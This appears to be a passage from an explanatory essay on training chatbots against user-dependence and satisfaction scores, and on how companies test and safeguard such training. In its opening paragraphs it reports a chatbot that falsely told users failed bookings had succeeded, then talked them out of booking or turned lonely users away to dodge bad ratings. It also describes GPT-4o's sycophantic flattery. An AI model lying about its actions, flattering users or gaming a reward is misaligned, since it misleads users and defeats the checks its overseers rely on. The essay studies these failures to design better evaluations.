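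In another setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the team used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began talking users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. This resembles turning lonely users away, because in both cases the chatbot avoids a bad rating by getting rid of the request.

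Standard tests of flattery and toxic language often missed the changes. In the therapy setting, adding ordinary safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend checking conversations like those used in training.

The experiment shows that such gaming is possible but not how common it would be with real users, since the team chose settings where they expected it. They also found no more harm when they trained on conversations of up to ten steps, because training became unstable. A questionnaire completed a month later is a much more distant reward, so the noise that makes dependence scores poor labels would also slow down gaming, at least the subtler kinds.

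A milder version of the problem reached real users in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began a full rollback three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes combined to weaken its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It calls this explanation an early assessment. Because it had also changed how ChatGPT handled memory and newer data, nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

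The problem got through partly because the checks had the same weakness as the training. A small test with real users, which looked at thumbs-up ratings among other things, gave good results. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It had no specific test for flattery at that stage, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. A reward for lower dependence could cause the opposite problem by making a model cold, and the model would still pass a release test that relied on the same dependence score.

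### How social platforms use survey answers

Social media companies have trained on survey answers for years, but mostly on answers about single posts or videos. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where staff from seven platforms compared methods. Five used surveys about individual items. Because few people answer, the companies train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One company said its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with real answers.

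YouTube, for example, asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts watch time as valuable only for videos rated four or five stars. It acknowledges that satisfaction isn't enough, since some viewers are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. For such topics, human evaluators judge the quality of the information, and their judgements can override viewers' ratings.

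Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on answers to one survey question about how well a video matches the viewer's interests. In a test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and total engagement by 5.2 per cent. Meta counts this rise in engagement as a success, so it did not have to choose between better ratings and its usual goals. A company that reduced compulsive use of its chatbot might well have to make that choice, because some of its most frequent users would visit less.

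Questions about a person's whole experience are closer to dependence scales. Two platforms at the workshop used surveys of overall satisfaction to evaluate changes, but most changes had effects too small to detect reliably. Effects on broad outcomes such as well-being were typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Specific experiences, such as teenagers receiving unwanted contact from strangers, were easier to change. A chatbot company might therefore learn more from asking users whether they had cancelled plans to keep chatting than from a general well-being score.

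Facebook's survey research on problematic use informed tools that let people see how long they had spent on the site, set a reminder to take a break and mute notifications. As far as the published accounts show, Facebook did not use the survey to train its ranking system.

### How OpenAI trains and tests for emotional reliance

OpenAI now trains ChatGPT to discourage emotional reliance, but it bases this training on judgements of replies rather than users' dependence scores. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that more than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating the models' replies or advising on the approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, and outside experts reviewed these guides.

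OpenAI's guide on emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. A reply counts as bad if it does not fully follow the guide. OpenAI also changed its broader rules for its models. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a commentary, quotes OpenAI's Jason Wolfe on a new section in those rules about avoiding patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance.

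OpenAI gives an example of a good reply to a user who says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The chatbot thanks them, says it is there to add to what people give them, "not replace them", and describes what real people can offer. It then asks what makes talking to it easier. The question might help the user understand their own habits, but it also invites them to keep chatting. Raters who see only the reply can't tell which will happen.

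OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways:

| Who or what judged the replies | Conversations | Compared with | Fall in bad replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's estimate | Recent ordinary use | The August version of GPT-5 | About 80% |
| Clinicians | Difficult cases | GPT-4o | 42% |
| Language models | Difficult cases | The August version of GPT-5 | 95% |

The last figure comes from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), in which the share of acceptable replies rose from 0.507 to 0.976. The 42 and 95 per cent figures come from different comparisons, so the gap between them does not prove that the automated judges were too generous. But OpenAI used the same guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so a high score shows mainly that the model learned to follow the guides.

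It is harder to establish whether the guides contain the right criteria. Across the mental health topics, clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Clinicians who guessed at random, calling half the replies acceptable, would agree 50 per cent of the time.

Neither document mentions checking the results with a validated scale, although OpenAI researchers had worked on the trial that used the PCUS and the craving items. ChatGPT's replies apparently improved by the company's standards, but OpenAI has not shown that users became less dependent. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment, so a survey of ordinary users would include very few of them.

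OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would test future models for emotional reliance as standard. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 August Updates* also list mental-health tests with simulated users, and the August document adds the company's first dedicated tests for users under 18. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI had the model write new final replies to conversations typical of ordinary use and labelled those replies automatically. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, saw no improvement on the emotional measures and described them as checks for policy violations. Tests with simulated users can reveal bad replies, but they can't measure whether real users lose sleep or neglect friends.

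### Which safeguards would work?

The simplest safeguard is to keep the dependence scale out of training. The company could train on clinicians' labels, then use the scale to compare the new chatbot with the old one. A fall in scores would be more believable because training had not rewarded it. YouTube holds back some survey answers to check its predictions, but this only tests how well the model predicts star ratings, not whether star ratings are the right thing to predict. A chatbot company would need to hold back the whole questionnaire, not just some people's answers.

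The protection weakens if the company keeps using the same scale to choose between versions. If it compares 20 new versions that are no better or worse than the current one, on average one will differ significantly by chance at the usual 5 per cent level. Retesting the chosen version on new users would catch most of these false positives, but it wouldn't catch a chatbot that had lowered scores by becoming colder, because its users really would score lower.

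For that, the company needs other measures. The table shows how far two further safeguards would catch each way of lowering a score.

| How the score falls | Combining several measures | Requiring that benefits do not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely users leave | Catches it if the company measures loneliness and surveys people who left | Catches it if the company surveys people who left |
| Replies become colder or less useful | May miss it | Catches it |
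| Users describe their use more favourably | Catches it only if one measure is not self-reported | Misses it |
| Reliance shifts from comfort to decisions | Catches it if the company scores the two separately | May miss it, because users may like the change |

Averaging the measures can hide a worsening in one of them. If emotional dependence falls by 0.4 points and cognitive reliance rises by 0.3, the average still improves. A better rule would require that no measure gets clearly worse, though this would produce more false alarms. With six unrelated measures and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on each, a harmless new version would fail about 26 per cent of the time. At least one measure, such as records of late-night use, should not rely on self-report, because a chatbot that changes how people see their habits could improve every questionnaire score at once.

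Requiring that benefits to users do not fall is the best protection against the chatbot becoming cold, but its value depends on what counts as a benefit. Time spent would be a poor measure, because helping someone who can't stop using the chatbot should reduce it. Satisfaction is also doubtful, since the Facebook users with problematic use valued the site more than the others did. Better measures would be whether people got correct answers and finished their tasks, and whether lonely users felt less lonely. The company should check lonely users separately, since the overall average could hide a loss among them. OpenAI made a simpler check when it tested "safety summaries" for conversations involving self-harm or harm to others. It found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries.

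These checks also need to run for longer than a typical product test. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment in which some users got a feed with fewer of the usual safeguards against low-quality content. After a month, these users were slightly more active than others, but after two years they were less active. Similarly, a chatbot that encourages people to see their friends might look worse at first, because people would use it less before they had gained much from going out.
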